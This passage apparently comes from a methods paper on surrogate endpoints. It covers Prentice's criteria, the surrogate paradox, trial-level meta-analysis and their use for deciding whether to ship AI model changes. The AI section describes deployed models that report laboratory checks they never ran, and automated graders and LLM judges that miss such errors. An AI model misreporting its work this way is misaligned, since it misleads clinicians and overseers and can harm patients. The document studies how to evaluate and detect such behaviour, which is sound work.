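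A doctor can use the relative effect to predict a new drug's effect on T from its effect on S, but only by assuming that the same ratio applies. Drugs A and B both improve the readings of half the patients, but Drug A reduces deaths by 10 points and Drug B by 4. Nobody could learn from a trial of Drug A alone that the ratio varies between drugs.

### Causes that the surrogate and the outcome share

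Even an infinitely large trial would not settle whether a treatment works through the surrogate. Randomisation makes the treatment groups alike at the start, but doctors measure the surrogate after treatment begins, so patients with a good reading on the drug may differ in other ways from patients with a good reading on placebo.

For example, suppose half the patients in each group of 200 are robust, with a 10% risk of death, and half are frail, with a 30% risk. On placebo, the robust patients have good readings and the frail ones have poor readings. The drug changes the readings of 50 frail patients from poor to good but has no effect on anyone's survival. On the drug, 100 robust and 50 frail patients therefore have good readings. Of these 150 patients, 25 die, or 17%, compared with 10% of those with good readings on placebo. The drug seems to harm patients with good readings, although 40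 patients die in each group.

Shared causes can also make a useless surrogate look perfect. For example, Drug A might act only on the 100 patients who absorb it well. It would improve their readings and, separately, prevent blood clots, which would cut their risk of death from 30% to 10%. The readings would have no influence on survival. The drug group would then have 15 deaths among 150 patients with good readings and 15 among 50 with poor ones, as in the table. The fourth criterion would hold perfectly, but a second drug that improved the same readings without preventing clots would not prevent any deaths.

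*Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* reviews this problem among other limitations. Comparing patients who happen to have the same reading is not the same as holding the reading fixed by experiment. Causal inference methods can correct for shared causes that investigators have measured. But estimates of the share of the effect that passes through the surrogate still depend on untestable assumptions, as Buyse and colleagues point out.

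In 2002, Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed an alternative called principal surrogacy, which Weir and Taylor describe. It compares the same patients under both treatments, and requires that the drug not affect the outcome of any patient whose reading would be the same on the drug as on placebo. This avoids comparing different kinds of people, but each patient receives only one treatment, so nobody can observe which patients belong in the comparison. The definition would also accept the reading in the blood-clot example, because the drug prevents clots only in patients whose readings it improves.

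Prentice's criteria have therefore been more useful for explaining what a surrogate must do than for approving one. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls his main requirement a very high and probably unrealistic standard. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for researchers planning trials, describes the criteria as important in concept but of limited use in practice.

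### The surrogate paradox

Drug C is an example of the surrogate paradox, which Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, named and defined. It improves readings but increases deaths from 50 to 54. For the three invented drugs the arithmetic is simple:

effect on deaths = change in share of good readings × difference in risk + leftover effect

The first part is 0.5 × (−20) = −10 points for every drug. The leftover effect is 0 for Drug A, +6 for Drug B and +12 for Drug C. The paradox appears when the leftover harm exceeds 10 points. Torcetrapib's side effects may have outweighed its benefits in the same way.

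A surrogate that meets the fourth criterion can still be unsafe. Chen and colleagues showed that the paradox can occur under this criterion and under stricter definitions, including principal surrogacy. Another invented drug illustrates how this can happen when the surrogate has three levels.

| Reading | Risk of death | Placebo: patients (deaths) | Drug D: patients (deaths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 20 (8) | 60 (24) |
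| Middle | 10% | 160 (16) | 20 (2) |
| High | 5% | 20 (1) | 120 (6) |
| All patients | | 200 (25) | 200 (32) |

If the levels are scored 0, 1 and 2, Drug D raises the average reading from 1.0 to 1.3. A higher reading always goes with a lower risk of death, and the risk at each level is the same on the drug as on placebo, so the fourth criterion holds exactly. Deaths still rise from 25 to 32, because the drug moves many patients from middle to high, which lowers their risk of death by 5 points each, but moves some from middle to low, which raises it by 30.

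Three conditions together rule out the paradox in a given trial, where a higher S is better and T is death:

- **No leftover harm.** At every reading, treated patients die no more often than untreated patients.
- **Better readings are never worse.** Among untreated patients, the death rate never rises as the reading improves.
- **The whole distribution improves.** Whatever cut-off one chooses, at least as large a share of treated as of untreated patients lies above it.

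The proof starts with the death rate among treated patients and turns it into the rate among untreated patients in two steps. The first step replaces the treated patients' risk of death at each reading with the untreated patients' risk. By the first condition, this cannot lower the rate. The second step replaces the treated patients' distribution of readings with the untreated patients' distribution. By the other two conditions, this moves weight towards readings with equal or higher risk, so it cannot lower the rate either. The death rate among untreated patients is therefore at least as high as the rate among treated patients.

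Drug C breaks the first condition and Drug D breaks the third. Investigators can check the third in a short trial, because it concerns only the surrogate, and the second in earlier data on untreated patients. To check the first, they would need outcomes for patients on the new treatment, but the surrogate was supposed to replace those outcomes. They therefore have to assume that the first condition holds, and they must base that assumption on what they know about how the treatment works.

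VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate Measures and Consistent Surrogates*, traced the paradox to three causes that can guide this judgement. The treatment may have a harmful effect that bypasses the surrogate. The surrogate and the outcome may share causes, which makes the association between them misleading. Or the treatment may improve the surrogate in patients other than those who benefit from the improvement. Suppose a better surrogate reading lowers the risk of death by 20 percentage points in 70% of patients and raises it by 20 points in the other 30%. Improving everyone's reading would lower the average risk by 8 points. But a drug that improved readings only in the 30% would raise the average risk by 6 points, even if it had no side effects.

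A good average can also hide harm to individuals. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) gives the example of a treatment that lowers everyone's risk of stroke. The lower risk would by itself lengthen everyone's life, but the treatment still kills some patients through a different effect.

### From one surrogate to a set

A treatment that works through several paths needs a surrogate on each of them. Economists have developed this idea because they often have many early measurements but must wait a long time for the outcome. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) combines the measurements into a single prediction of the outcome.

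Their method uses two sets of data. In an experiment, researchers know who received the treatment and observe the early measurements S, but not yet the outcome T. In a separate set of older records, they observe S and T, but need not know who was treated. From the records they estimate the surrogate index, which is the average outcome among people with given values of S and given background characteristics X:

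index(s, x) = E[T | S = s, X = x]

Researchers then calculate the index for everyone in the experiment. If the treatment was randomly assigned, its estimated effect on T is the treated group's average index minus the comparison group's.

Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. Suppose also that in older records, each extra maths point goes with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of finishing school, and each extra reading point with a 1 percentage point higher chance. The predicted effect on graduation is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points. The researchers estimate the weights from the older records, so they do not have to guess how much each score matters.

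The prediction is correct under three assumptions. First, the experiment compares like with like, which randomisation ensures. Second, the whole set meets Prentice's fourth criterion: among people with the same S and X, the outcome T does not depend on the treatment. Third, the experiment and the records are comparable, meaning that S and X predict T in the same way in both. Athey and colleagues proved that data of this kind cannot test the three assumptions, even jointly, because nobody in either dataset has both a known treatment and a known outcome. If the leftover effect is never larger than some amount c, and the other assumptions hold, the resulting error cannot exceed c, but c has to come from outside the data.

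Adding measurements makes the fourth criterion more plausible if they cover paths the set has missed. A school programme might raise wages through maths, language and social skills, so an index of maths scores alone would miss the other two paths. A second maths test would help only by measuring the same skill with less error.

Athey and colleagues also describe an online shop that uses clicks on advertisements to predict purchases. People who click on informative advertisements tend to be interested in the product, so clicks predict purchases. A clickbait advertisement raises clicks without raising interest. Adding the time visitors spend on the website would probably reduce the resulting prediction error, because people tricked into clicking tend to leave quickly.

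If an AI developer's core test set already covers lies that please users, adding ten more tests for such lies would not show whether a model in a clinic claims to have run checks that it skipped.

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California. A randomised trial with 5,445 participants had found that the programme raised average employment over nine years by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set these long-term results aside and built an index from the records of 13,725 people in three other places, using employment, earnings and welfare payments in the first months after the programme began. With three months of data, the index predicted a gain of 1.1 points. With eighteen months, it predicted 6.1. The programme's effect faded over time, so assuming that the average gain over the first eighteen months would last would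 have given too high an estimate, 11.7 points.

This was a relatively easy case, because early employment is part of nine-year employment and the records came from the same kind of programme in the same state. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a library of indices, each containing the smallest set of measurements that has matched the long-term results of several different programmes, rather than trusting an index after a single success.

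## Trial-level surrogacy: do effects on the surrogate predict effects on the outcome?

A surrogate has trial-level surrogacy if, across many trials, a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the true endpoint. Statisticians have compared trials in this way since the 1990s, because a single trial cannot show whether the next drug will follow the same pattern.

If a surrogate correlates with the outcome across patients, a doctor can use it to judge how one patient will fare. But a regulator judging a new drug by its effect on the surrogate needs to know how well such effects have predicted effects on the outcome in earlier trials.

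### The two-stage model

*The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000) introduced the standard method, which uses individual patients' records from several randomised trials.

In the first stage, researchers analyse each trial separately. For trial i, with Z = 0 for patients in the comparison group and Z = 1 for treated patients, they fit two equations:

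S = m_i + α_i Z + e_S

T = n_i + β_i Z + e_T

Here m_i and n_i are the averages in the comparison group, and α_i and β_i are the treatment's effects on S and T. The terms e_S and e_T are the distances between a patient's own results and the average for that patient's group. If patients with unusually good readings also have unusually good outcomes, e_S and e_T rise and fall together. The individual-level R² measures how closely they do so:

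R²(individual) = Cov(e_S, e_T)² / (Var(e_S) × Var(e_T))

Var is the variance, a measure of spread, and Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together.

Each trial now supplies one pair of effects, α_i and β_i. In the second stage, researchers relate the pairs to each other across trials:

R²(trial) = Cov(α_i, β_i)² / (Var(α_i) × Var(β_i))

The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in effects on T that effects on S explain. It ranges from 0, where the effect on the surrogate does not help predict the effect on the outcome, to 1, where it determines that effect exactly. A fuller version also uses m_i, the comparison group's average reading, in case it improves the prediction.

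For a new trial with a known effect α_0 on the surrogate, the predicted effect on the outcome is

β_0 = average β + [Cov(α_i, β_i) / Var(α_i)] × (α_0 − average α)

and the variance left around this prediction is Var(β_i) × (1 − R²(trial)). The method does not require a significant effect in any one trial, as Prentice's criteria do in practice. It does require the effects to differ between trials, because otherwise there is no variation to explain.

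Buyse and colleagues applied the method to 1,194 patients with advanced ovarian cancer, using the time until the cancer progressed as a surrogate for survival. They had only four trials, so they split the two largest by hospital to get 50 units. The individual-level R² was 0.89 and the trial-level R² was 0.94. They concluded that time to progression could replace survival, although it would save little time because most patients died within a year of progressing. They also reanalysed the macular degeneration trial, using vision at six months as a surrogate for vision at one year. Across 36 hospitals, the individual-level R² was 0.48 and the trial-level R² was 0.69, which they judged too low.

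### An example with eight trials

Suppose eight trials have each compared a different drug with placebo. All are so large that errors in the estimated effects don't matter.

| Trial | Improvement in surrogate (points) | Deaths prevented per 1,000 patients | Value on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 5 | 6 | 11 | 11 |
| 6 | 7 | 12 | 13 |
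| 7 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
| 8 | 9 | 21 | 17 |

The average improvement is 5 points and the average benefit is 9 deaths prevented. The squared distances from these averages add up to 60 for the surrogate and 300 for deaths, and the products of the paired distances add up to 120. The best-fitting line therefore has a slope of 120/60 = 2 and an intercept of 9 − 2 × 5 = −1:

deaths prevented = −1 + 2 × improvement in surrogate

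The trial-level R² is 120² / (60 × 300) = 0.8.

Now a ninth drug improves the surrogate by 6 points, and nobody has counted deaths yet. The line predicts 11 deaths prevented per 1,000 patients. The eight trials scatter around the line, so the ninth will probably miss it too. The 95% prediction interval is

prediction ± 2.45 × 3.16 × √(1 + 1/8 + (α_0 − 5)²/60)

The factor 3.16 is the typical distance of a trial from the line, and 2.45 is the multiplier that gives 95% coverage with eight trials. The terms after the 1 allow for uncertainty about the line itself, which grows as α_0 moves away from the average of 5. For this drug the interval runs from 2.7 to 19.3, so a benefit is very likely but its size is uncertain. For a drug that improves the surrogate by 3 points, the interval runs from −3.4 to 13.4. It would still have roughly a 10% chance of preventing no deaths or causing some, even though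 the R² is high.

A regulator cannot tell from R² which of these drugs to trust, so Burzykowski and Buyse (2006), in *Surrogate threshold effect*, proposed a measure on the surrogate's own scale. The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on the surrogate from which one can predict a non-zero effect on the true endpoint. In the example, it is about 4.6 points. There the line predicts 8.2 deaths prevented, with a margin of error of 8.2, so the lower end of the prediction interval is zero.

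A real trial would estimate the drug's effect on the surrogate with some error, and a standard error of 1 point would raise the threshold to about 5.3. A weaker relation also raises the threshold. If every trial lay twice as far from the line, R² would fall to 0.5 and the threshold would exceed 10 points, a larger effect than any of the eight drugs achieved. The surrogate would be useless for approving drugs of this kind, even though it would still explain half of the variation in their benefits.

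### Working from trial results alone

Researchers often cannot get patient records from every trial. Daniels and Hughes (1997), in *Meta-analysis for the evaluation of potential surrogate markers*, had already developed a method that mainly needs each trial's estimated effects and their standard errors. They assumed a line,

β_i = λ0 + λ1 α_i + leftover, where the leftover has variance τ²

and estimated it by Bayesian methods, which express uncertainty about each quantity as a probability distribution. Unlike Buyse and colleagues, they did not assume that effects on the surrogate follow a normal distribution across trials.

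Under their model, a good surrogate meets three requirements. The slope λ1 should differ from zero. The leftover variance τ² should be close to zero, so that trials lie near the line. The intercept λ0 should be zero, because otherwise the model would predict an effect on the outcome even for a drug that leaves the surrogate unchanged.

Daniels and Hughes used 24 treatment comparisons from 15 trials to test the CD4 count, the number of a type of immune cell in the blood, as a surrogate for AIDS or death in people with HIV. A drug that raised the count by 50 cells more than its comparator after six months was associated with a rate of AIDS or death about 35% lower over two years. They also predicted each comparison's result from the other 23, and all 24 results fell within their 95% intervals. This test was easy to pass because the intervals were wide and only one excluded the possibility of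 no effect.

They also calculated what amounts to an early surrogate threshold effect. With the precision typical of these trials, a new drug would have to raise the count by 30 to 40 cells more than its comparator before a benefit was reasonably certain. Only eight of the 24 comparisons showed a difference of at least 30 cells.

### Why neither level implies the other

A surrogate can meet Prentice's criteria perfectly in every trial and still have a trial-level R² of zero. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, a paper on testing changes to AI products, proved this with an invented example. In every trial, the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate, but the strength and direction of the link between surrogate and outcome vary. Four kinds of trial are equally common:

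| Effect on S | Change in T for each point of S | Effect on T |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −1 |

Within each trial, the outcome no longer depends on the treatment once the surrogate is known, so the fourth criterion holds. Across trials, an effect of 1 on the surrogate goes with benefit in half the trials and harm in the other half, and so does an effect of 2. The effect on the surrogate therefore doesn't predict whether a new treatment helps. Real links rarely reverse like this, but a link that only varies in strength also weakens the prediction.

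Schultzberg's other example shows the reverse. In each trial, the treatment raises S and T by the same amount, δ_i, which differs from trial to trial. Individual patients also vary for unrelated reasons:

S = δ_i Z + noise

T = δ_i Z + separate noise

The effects on S and T are equal in every trial, so the trial-level R² is 1. But among patients on the same treatment, S does not predict T, so the individual-level R² is 0. Prentice's fourth criterion also fails, because a treated patient has a higher expected T than an untreated patient with the same S.

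The CD4 count is a milder, real example of this. Analyses within single trials suggested that it explained no more than about 30% of the benefit of zidovudine, an early HIV drug, yet it predicted effects across trials fairly well. Daniels and Hughes pointed out that a surrogate can miss much of a treatment's effect and still predict it, if it misses a similar share for every treatment. Random variation in individual counts may also have made CD4 look like a worse surrogate within trials than it was.

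Researchers disagree about whether a surrogate needs both properties. Buyse and colleagues called a surrogate valid only if both R² values were close to 1, and thought one with a low individual-level R² was unlikely to be good even if its trial-level R² was perfect. Schultzberg argues that a decision about a new intervention depends only on the trial-level relation. That is correct if the relation is known and continues to hold. In practice, researchers estimate it from a few trials, so a strong link within patients is some evidence that the pattern is not a coincidence.

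### Pathological complete response in breast cancer

Some patients with breast cancer take drugs before surgery to shrink the tumour. If the tissue removed in surgery contains no invasive cancer, the patient has had a pathological complete response. Patients with this response do much better than others, and doctors can assess it within months, so it looked like an ideal surrogate for event-free survival, the time until the cancer progresses or returns or the patient dies.

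Cortazar and colleagues (2014) examined complete response as a surrogate for event-free survival in 12 randomised trials with 11,955 patients. Patients with a complete response had events at less than half the rate of other patients (hazard ratio 0.44, 95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.51). But across trials, the R² between treatment effects on complete response and on event-free survival was only 0.03 (interval 0 to 0.25), so treatments that produced more complete responses did not reliably produce longer event-free survival.

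In their 2022 review, Buyse and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the gap. The drugs may affect survival directly, for example through delayed toxicity. Patients with less dangerous tumours may both respond better and live longer. Patients who did not respond may also have received more aggressive treatment after surgery.

Defenders of the surrogate replied that 12 trials were too few, and that the trials mixed different types of breast cancer and widely varying treatments. Arithmetic supports part of this defence. Suppose 40% of patients without a complete response have an event within five years, against 20% of those with one, which matches a hazard ratio of about 0.44. A drug that raises the response rate from 20% to 30% would then lower the event rate only from 36% to 34%, even if every additional responder gained the full benefit. In a trial with 1,000 patients, about the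 average for these trials, the standard error of that difference is 3 percentage points. Chance variation would therefore hide most of the relationship between response rates and event rates, so the low R² does not prove that complete responses are worthless as a goal of treatment.

It means that nobody could use them to predict a new drug's benefit. The 2022 review rightly rejects some defenders' argument that the strong link among patients was enough to justify the surrogate. The FDA accepts complete response for accelerated approval but requires evidence of long-term benefit for full approval.

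Disease-free survival after surgery for HER2-positive breast cancer was a far better trial-level surrogate. In eight trials with 21,480 patients, its trial-level R² for overall survival was 0.85 (interval 0.67 to 1.00), though the analysts had excluded one outlying trial. Among individual patients, its correlation with overall survival was 0.90. A clinician looking only at patient-level correlations would have considered both surrogates excellent.

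### Too few trials

Two trials always lie on a line, so they give an R² of 1. With a few more trials, the estimate is still unreliable. In the eight-trial example, R² is 0.8, but an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 0.96. With 32 trials scattered in the same way, the interval would run from 0.63 to 0.90, and the surrogate threshold effect would fall from 4.6 to about 3.4 points.

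Adding more trials improves an estimate of trial-level surrogacy much more than enlarging the existing ones. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) reports an analysis of antibody levels as a surrogate in six vaccine trials, in which the confidence intervals were too wide to support a conclusion. The analysts then altered the data to see what would narrow them. Cutting the error variance within each trial to a quarter, roughly the effect of having four times as many patients, narrowed the intervals only slightly, whereas including each trial four times, for a total of 24, narrowed them substantially.

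With only a few trials, researchers can validate a weak surrogate or reject a good one. *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics* (2026) describes simulations in which the researchers set the true strength of the trial-level association. When it was 0.30, the surrogate passed full validation in about 3–6% of runs. When it was 0.65, which the researchers also considered too weak, the surrogate passed in about a quarter of runs. When it was 0.95 and the individual-level association was also strong, the surrogate should have passed but failed in roughly 30% of runs.

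Sometimes the full model cannot be fitted. In simulations with ten small trials whose effects differed little, Buyse and colleagues found that the software reached a solution in only 44% of runs, compared with 98% for 50 such trials. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) could not fit the model to either of its two real datasets and instead used a weighted regression of one set of estimated effects on the other.

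Splitting trials by hospital or doctor creates more units, but each is very small. Molenberghs, Burzykowski and colleagues (2008), in *The Meta-analytic Framework for the Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, faced this choice with five schizophrenia trials. A regression on only five trials could give an overly optimistic R², but the 176 participating doctors had treated as few as two patients each.

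### Noisy estimates of the effects

Errors in the estimated effects can make a surrogate look worse or better than it is. Let κ_S be the variance of the errors in the effects on S, divided by the variance of the true effects, and let κ_T be the same ratio for T. Let ρ be the correlation between the two kinds of error, and R the true correlation between effects. A formula that Burzykowski, in *Meta-analysis and validation of surrogate endpoints*, discusses gives the correlation that researchers will observe:

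observed correlation = (R + ρ √(κ_S κ_T)) / √((1 + κ_S)(1 + κ_T))

If the errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and noise only weakens the relation. In an example from Schultzberg, the true R² is 0.6, κ_S is 0.25 and κ_T is 1. The observed R² is then 0.6 / (1.25 × 2) = 0.24, so a useful surrogate looks poor.

In medical trials, the errors are usually correlated because the same patients supply both measurements. If a treatment group contains healthier patients by chance, both effects will look too favourable. Suppose the true effects are unrelated, the errors have nine times the variance of the true effects, and the correlation between the errors, ρ, is 0.94, about the correlation among patients in the ovarian cancer data. The observed correlation between the effects is then 0.94 × 9/10 = 0.85, which gives an R² of 0.72, even though it comes entirely from the correlation among patients.

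The ovarian cancer result is vulnerable to this problem because some of its 50 units contained only two patients. In his slides, Burzykowski calls validation by hospital problematic. A model that allows for the errors gave a similar R² of 0.95, but with a standard error of 0.098, compared with 0.017 for the simpler method. The relation may well be as strong as it looked, but the evidence for it is weaker than the simpler method suggested.

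Statistical correction also cannot make up for a lack of informative trials. Burzykowski lists the estimated effects from ten trials in advanced colorectal cancer, with progression-free survival as the surrogate for overall survival. The R² is 0.93 before correction for errors and 0.98 after. But in one trial of only 148 patients, the treatment had a far larger effect on both endpoints than in any other trial. Leaving out that trial reduces the uncorrected R² to 0.55.

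A later analysis of 22 colorectal trials with 16,762 patients found an R² of 0.46. In a 2022 review, Buyse and colleagues link the decline to better treatments for patients whose cancer has progressed, which can prolong survival whatever drug they took first. That is plausible, but the original figure may also have depended heavily on a single trial.

### Relations that differ by drug class

Earlier colorectal cancer trials mostly compared types of chemotherapy, while later ones included drugs that target particular molecules in the tumour. In *Bayesian hierarchical meta‐analytic methods for modeling surrogate relationships*, Papanikos, Thompson and colleagues (2020) consider it unreasonable to assume that effects on the surrogate and the outcome are related in the same way for all these treatments.

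Pooling different drug classes can even create a correlation that exists in none of them. Suppose older drugs have small effects on both the surrogate and survival, newer drugs have large effects on both, and the two effects are unrelated within each class. Schultzberg gives a numerical example where the R² is 0 within each class but 0.81 when the classes are combined. The effect on the surrogate then only distinguishes old drugs from new ones, so it cannot help anyone choose between two new drugs.

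Analysing each class separately avoids this, but may leave only three or four trials in each. Hierarchical models offer a compromise by giving each class j its own slope, λ1_j, and assuming that the slopes vary around a common average. The fewer trials a class has, the more the model pulls its slope towards that average.

For example, suppose three trials of a new class give an estimated slope of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.3. In other classes, the slopes average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Weighting each figure by the inverse of its variance gives the new class a slope of about 0.62 with a standard error of about 0.17. This is an improvement if the new class resembles the others. If its true slope is 0.2, the combined estimate is less accurate than the original, despite its smaller standard error.

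Papanikos and colleagues therefore also developed a version that allows a class to be unlike the rest. The data partly determine how much the estimate for each class draws on the other classes. But with only three trials in a class, the data will often be too weak to show whether that class is similar to the others.

### Combining several surrogates

When a drug works through several paths, researchers can use its effects on several surrogates to predict its effect on the outcome:

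β_i = λ0 + λ1 α_1i + λ2 α_2i + leftover

*Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* sets out multivariate meta-analysis models of this kind for multiple sclerosis. The true endpoint is worsening disability, and the surrogates are the relapse rate and the number of active lesions on brain scans. One version allows the treatment effects on all three to be correlated. Another assumes that some of these effects are unrelated once the others are known, which leaves fewer quantities to estimate. To check the predictions, the researchers hide one trial's effect on disability, predict it from that trial's two surrogate effects and the other trials, and repeat this for each trial.

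A second surrogate can make predictions more precise, but each added surrogate also makes it easier to fit past trials by chance. With eight trials, three surrogates unrelated to the outcome will produce an R² of 3/7, or 0.43, on average, and seven will produce a perfect fit.

The surrogate index avoids much of this problem. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* first combines each patient's measurements into one predicted outcome, then tests whether effects on this index predict effects on the true endpoint across trials. The weights on the measurements are estimated from thousands of patients, so only one relation has to be estimated from the few trials. However, the weights come from differences between patients, so an index can have the same weakness as complete response in breast cancer.

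### Prediction without causation

A high trial-level R² supports predictions about similar treatments, but does not show that the surrogate causes the outcome. In Schultzberg's example with an R² of 1, changing the surrogate without the treatment would not change the outcome. Drugs that act on a surrogate and separately prevent blood clots could produce the same pattern if stronger drugs did more of both. Randomisation doesn't rule this out, because the size of each drug's effect on the surrogate isn't assigned at random.

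Causation matters less if the next drug works like the earlier ones. The prediction interval and the surrogate threshold effect both assume that the new trial comes from the same population as the old ones. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) notes the same limitation in methods that estimate the probability of a surrogate paradox in a new trial. These methods work well when there are many earlier trials and the statistical model is correct.

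Buyse and colleagues called it a "leap of faith", resting mainly on biology, to assume that the old relation between surrogate and outcome still applies to a drug with a new mechanism. With LDL cholesterol as the surrogate, for example, no analysis of the statin trials could have revealed torcetrapib's effects on aldosterone and blood pressure.

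## Applying the criteria to AI models and model changes

To apply the medical criteria to AI models, a developer has to decide what counts as a trial, an outcome and a patient. Trials and outcomes have clear counterparts, but patients do not, so developers can seldom check Prentice's criteria, which compare patients with each other. Trial-level surrogacy carries over much better because it compares whole trials.

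### Patients, trials and outcomes

| Medicine | AI model |
|---|---|
| Treatment | A change to the model, such as new training, a new prompt or a new release |
| Trial | A comparison of the model before and after one change |
| Surrogate endpoint | The core score |
| True endpoint | The misbehaviour rate in a deployment domain |
| Patient | A conversation, a user or a whole model |

Investigators in a medical trial measure the surrogate and the outcome in the same person. If a patient's blood pressure falls in March and the patient has a stroke in October, the investigators can record both. In AI, none of the three candidates for the role of the patient allows both to be measured in the same subject.

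No single conversation has both a core test score and a real outcome, because no doctor acts on the answers given in the core test set, and conversations in the clinic were never part of the test. Users have no core score either, because they appear only in real use. A whole model has both a core score and a misbehaviour rate, but only one of each, so comparing an old version with a new one yields two data points. Prentice's fourth criterion requires that treated and untreated units with the same surrogate reading have the same outcomes, and two data points are not enough to test this.

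A developer could create a common unit by having an LLM judge score real clinic conversations that doctors also review. This would help with monitoring by showing whether the judge's scores predict the doctors' verdicts. But the developer relies on the core test set before release, and this comparison would not test whether that set predicts anything about the model's behaviour in the clinic.

*When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) shows that the choice of unit also affects what a comparison measures. If a developer runs both versions of a model on the same fixed prompts, the unit is a prompt. In an A/B test, which randomly assigns each user to one version, the unit is a user. The two methods can favour different versions even with unlimited data, because users change what they ask for in response to the answers they get.

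In Li's example, an old model and a new model both write usable routine emails 90% of the time. The old model succeeds with 30% of difficult emails and the new one with 70%. The new model's routine emails are also more often excellent, which encourages users to bring it harder work. In the second round, eight in nine requests to the new model are difficult, compared with one in nine for the old model. The new model's overall success rate in that round is therefore 72%, below the old model's 83%, even though the new model is at least as good at both kinds of email.

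A new version can misbehave less often on every kind of task and still misbehave more often overall, if users give it more of the difficult tasks. Suppose the old version misbehaves in 1% of simple prescription checks and 5% of complicated ones, and the new version in 0.8% and 4%. If complicated checks were 10% of those doctors gave the old version, but are 50% of those they trust to the new one, the misbehaviour rate in the clinic rises from 1.4% to 2.4%. Whether patients are worse off depends on how often doctors make mistakes when they do the complicated checks themselves.

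According to Li, the two methods must agree if the difference between the versions on the old version's prompts is at least as large as the shift in the mix of prompts multiplied by the spread in the new version's results. In the clinic, the difference on the old mix is 0.28 percentage points. The condition fails because the shift is 40% of prompts and the spread is 3.2 points, and their product is 1.28 points. Some AI companies test a new model by replaying prompts that users sent to the current one. Li points out that the difference in safety incidents they find may not match the difference after release, since users may send the new model riskier prompts.

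### Four claims about validity

A developer who calls a test "valid" may mean any of four things, which Schultzberg distinguishes.

| Claim | Unit | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The judge agrees with humans | One output | The judge's verdicts next to those of human experts |
| The test ranks models correctly | One model | Test scores next to human assessments of many models |
| Unit-level surrogacy | One user in a trial | A score and an outcome for the same user |
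| Trial-level surrogacy | One change to a model | Effects of many past changes on the score and on the outcome |

Developers mostly collect evidence for the first two claims, and even the first can be hard to establish. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, took correct records of AI agents working with patient files and inserted one clinical error, such as a wrong dose or a skipped laboratory check, into each of 416 copies. Six LLM judges then assessed the originals and the copies. Judges given only the agent's final answer could not detect errors that left the answer unchanged, and they wrongly flagged 56% of the correct records. Judges also given the agent's actions and the hospital system's replies flagged copies with these errors about 81 percentage points more often than the originals, and wrongly flagged about 7% of the correct records.

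This matters for the developer's clinic, where the model's typical misbehaviour is reporting a check it never ran. The automatic grader that came with Ghafouri's set of tasks passed all 38 records in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check. The LLM judges, combined with a rule-based program that could read the full patient file, caught 97% of the inserted errors.

Even a perfect judge would only make the core score an accurate measure of behaviour on the core tests. The second claim isn't enough either, because a test may correctly rank a weak model below a strong one and still fail to distinguish two versions of the same model. The third claim usually lacks a common unit, and a surrogate can satisfy it perfectly even when the trial-level R² is zero.

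A release decision is a choice between the old version and the new one. The developer knows how the change affected the core score and wants to know how likely it is to make behaviour worse in a given deployment domain. The only direct evidence is a record of how earlier changes affected both the core score and behaviour in that domain. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) also borrows a condition from surrogate-endpoint theory, that a proxy must predict the true endpoint in the target population.

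### The rule: ship, test or kill

Schultzberg turns trial-level surrogacy into a decision rule. The developer ships a change if the risk that it makes the outcome worse, or no better, is at most some limit, such as 10%. The developer abandons the change if the chance that it improves the outcome is at most 10%, and runs an A/B test in all other cases.

The worked example is a customer support agent. The surrogate is the share of replies that an LLM judge considers correct, and the outcome is the share of customers whose problem is really solved. All effects are in percentage points. Past changes raised the score by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and raised the outcome by 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The true R² between the two effects is 0.6, and the developer measures the score of a new change with a standard error of 1. If the effects follow a normal distribution,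 the best prediction is

effect on outcome = 0.05 + 0.093 × (measured effect on score − 0.5)

with a typical error of 0.216. A normally distributed quantity has a 10% chance of falling more than 1.28 standard deviations below its mean. The predicted gain must therefore be at least 1.28 × 0.216 = 0.277, and the score must rise by 2.94 points to reach it. This is the surrogate threshold effect, with an allowance for noise in the new measurement. The developer kills changes that lower the score by more than 3.02 points.

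With these figures, the developer ships 14% of changes, rejects 6% and still has to A/B test the remaining 80%. A change exactly at the threshold has a 10% risk of failing to improve the outcome, but of all the changes the developer ships, about 5% fail to improve it.

A better surrogate would replace more A/B tests. With an R² of 0.9, the threshold falls to 1.85 points, and with an R² of 0.3 it rises to 4.84. Measurement error matters about as much. If the standard error of the score doubles to 2 points, the threshold rises to 5.18, even though the true relation is just as strong.

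### Removing noise from past results

The developer has to estimate the true R² from past changes whose effects were measured with error. In the example, this error reduces an R² of 0.6 to an observed 0.24. The developer can correct for it by subtracting the error variance, calculated from the size of each test.

| | Observed | Error | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of effects on the score | 5 | 1 | 4 |
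| Variance of effects on the outcome | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Covariance | 0.465 | 0 | 0.465 |
| R² | 0.24 | | 0.6 |

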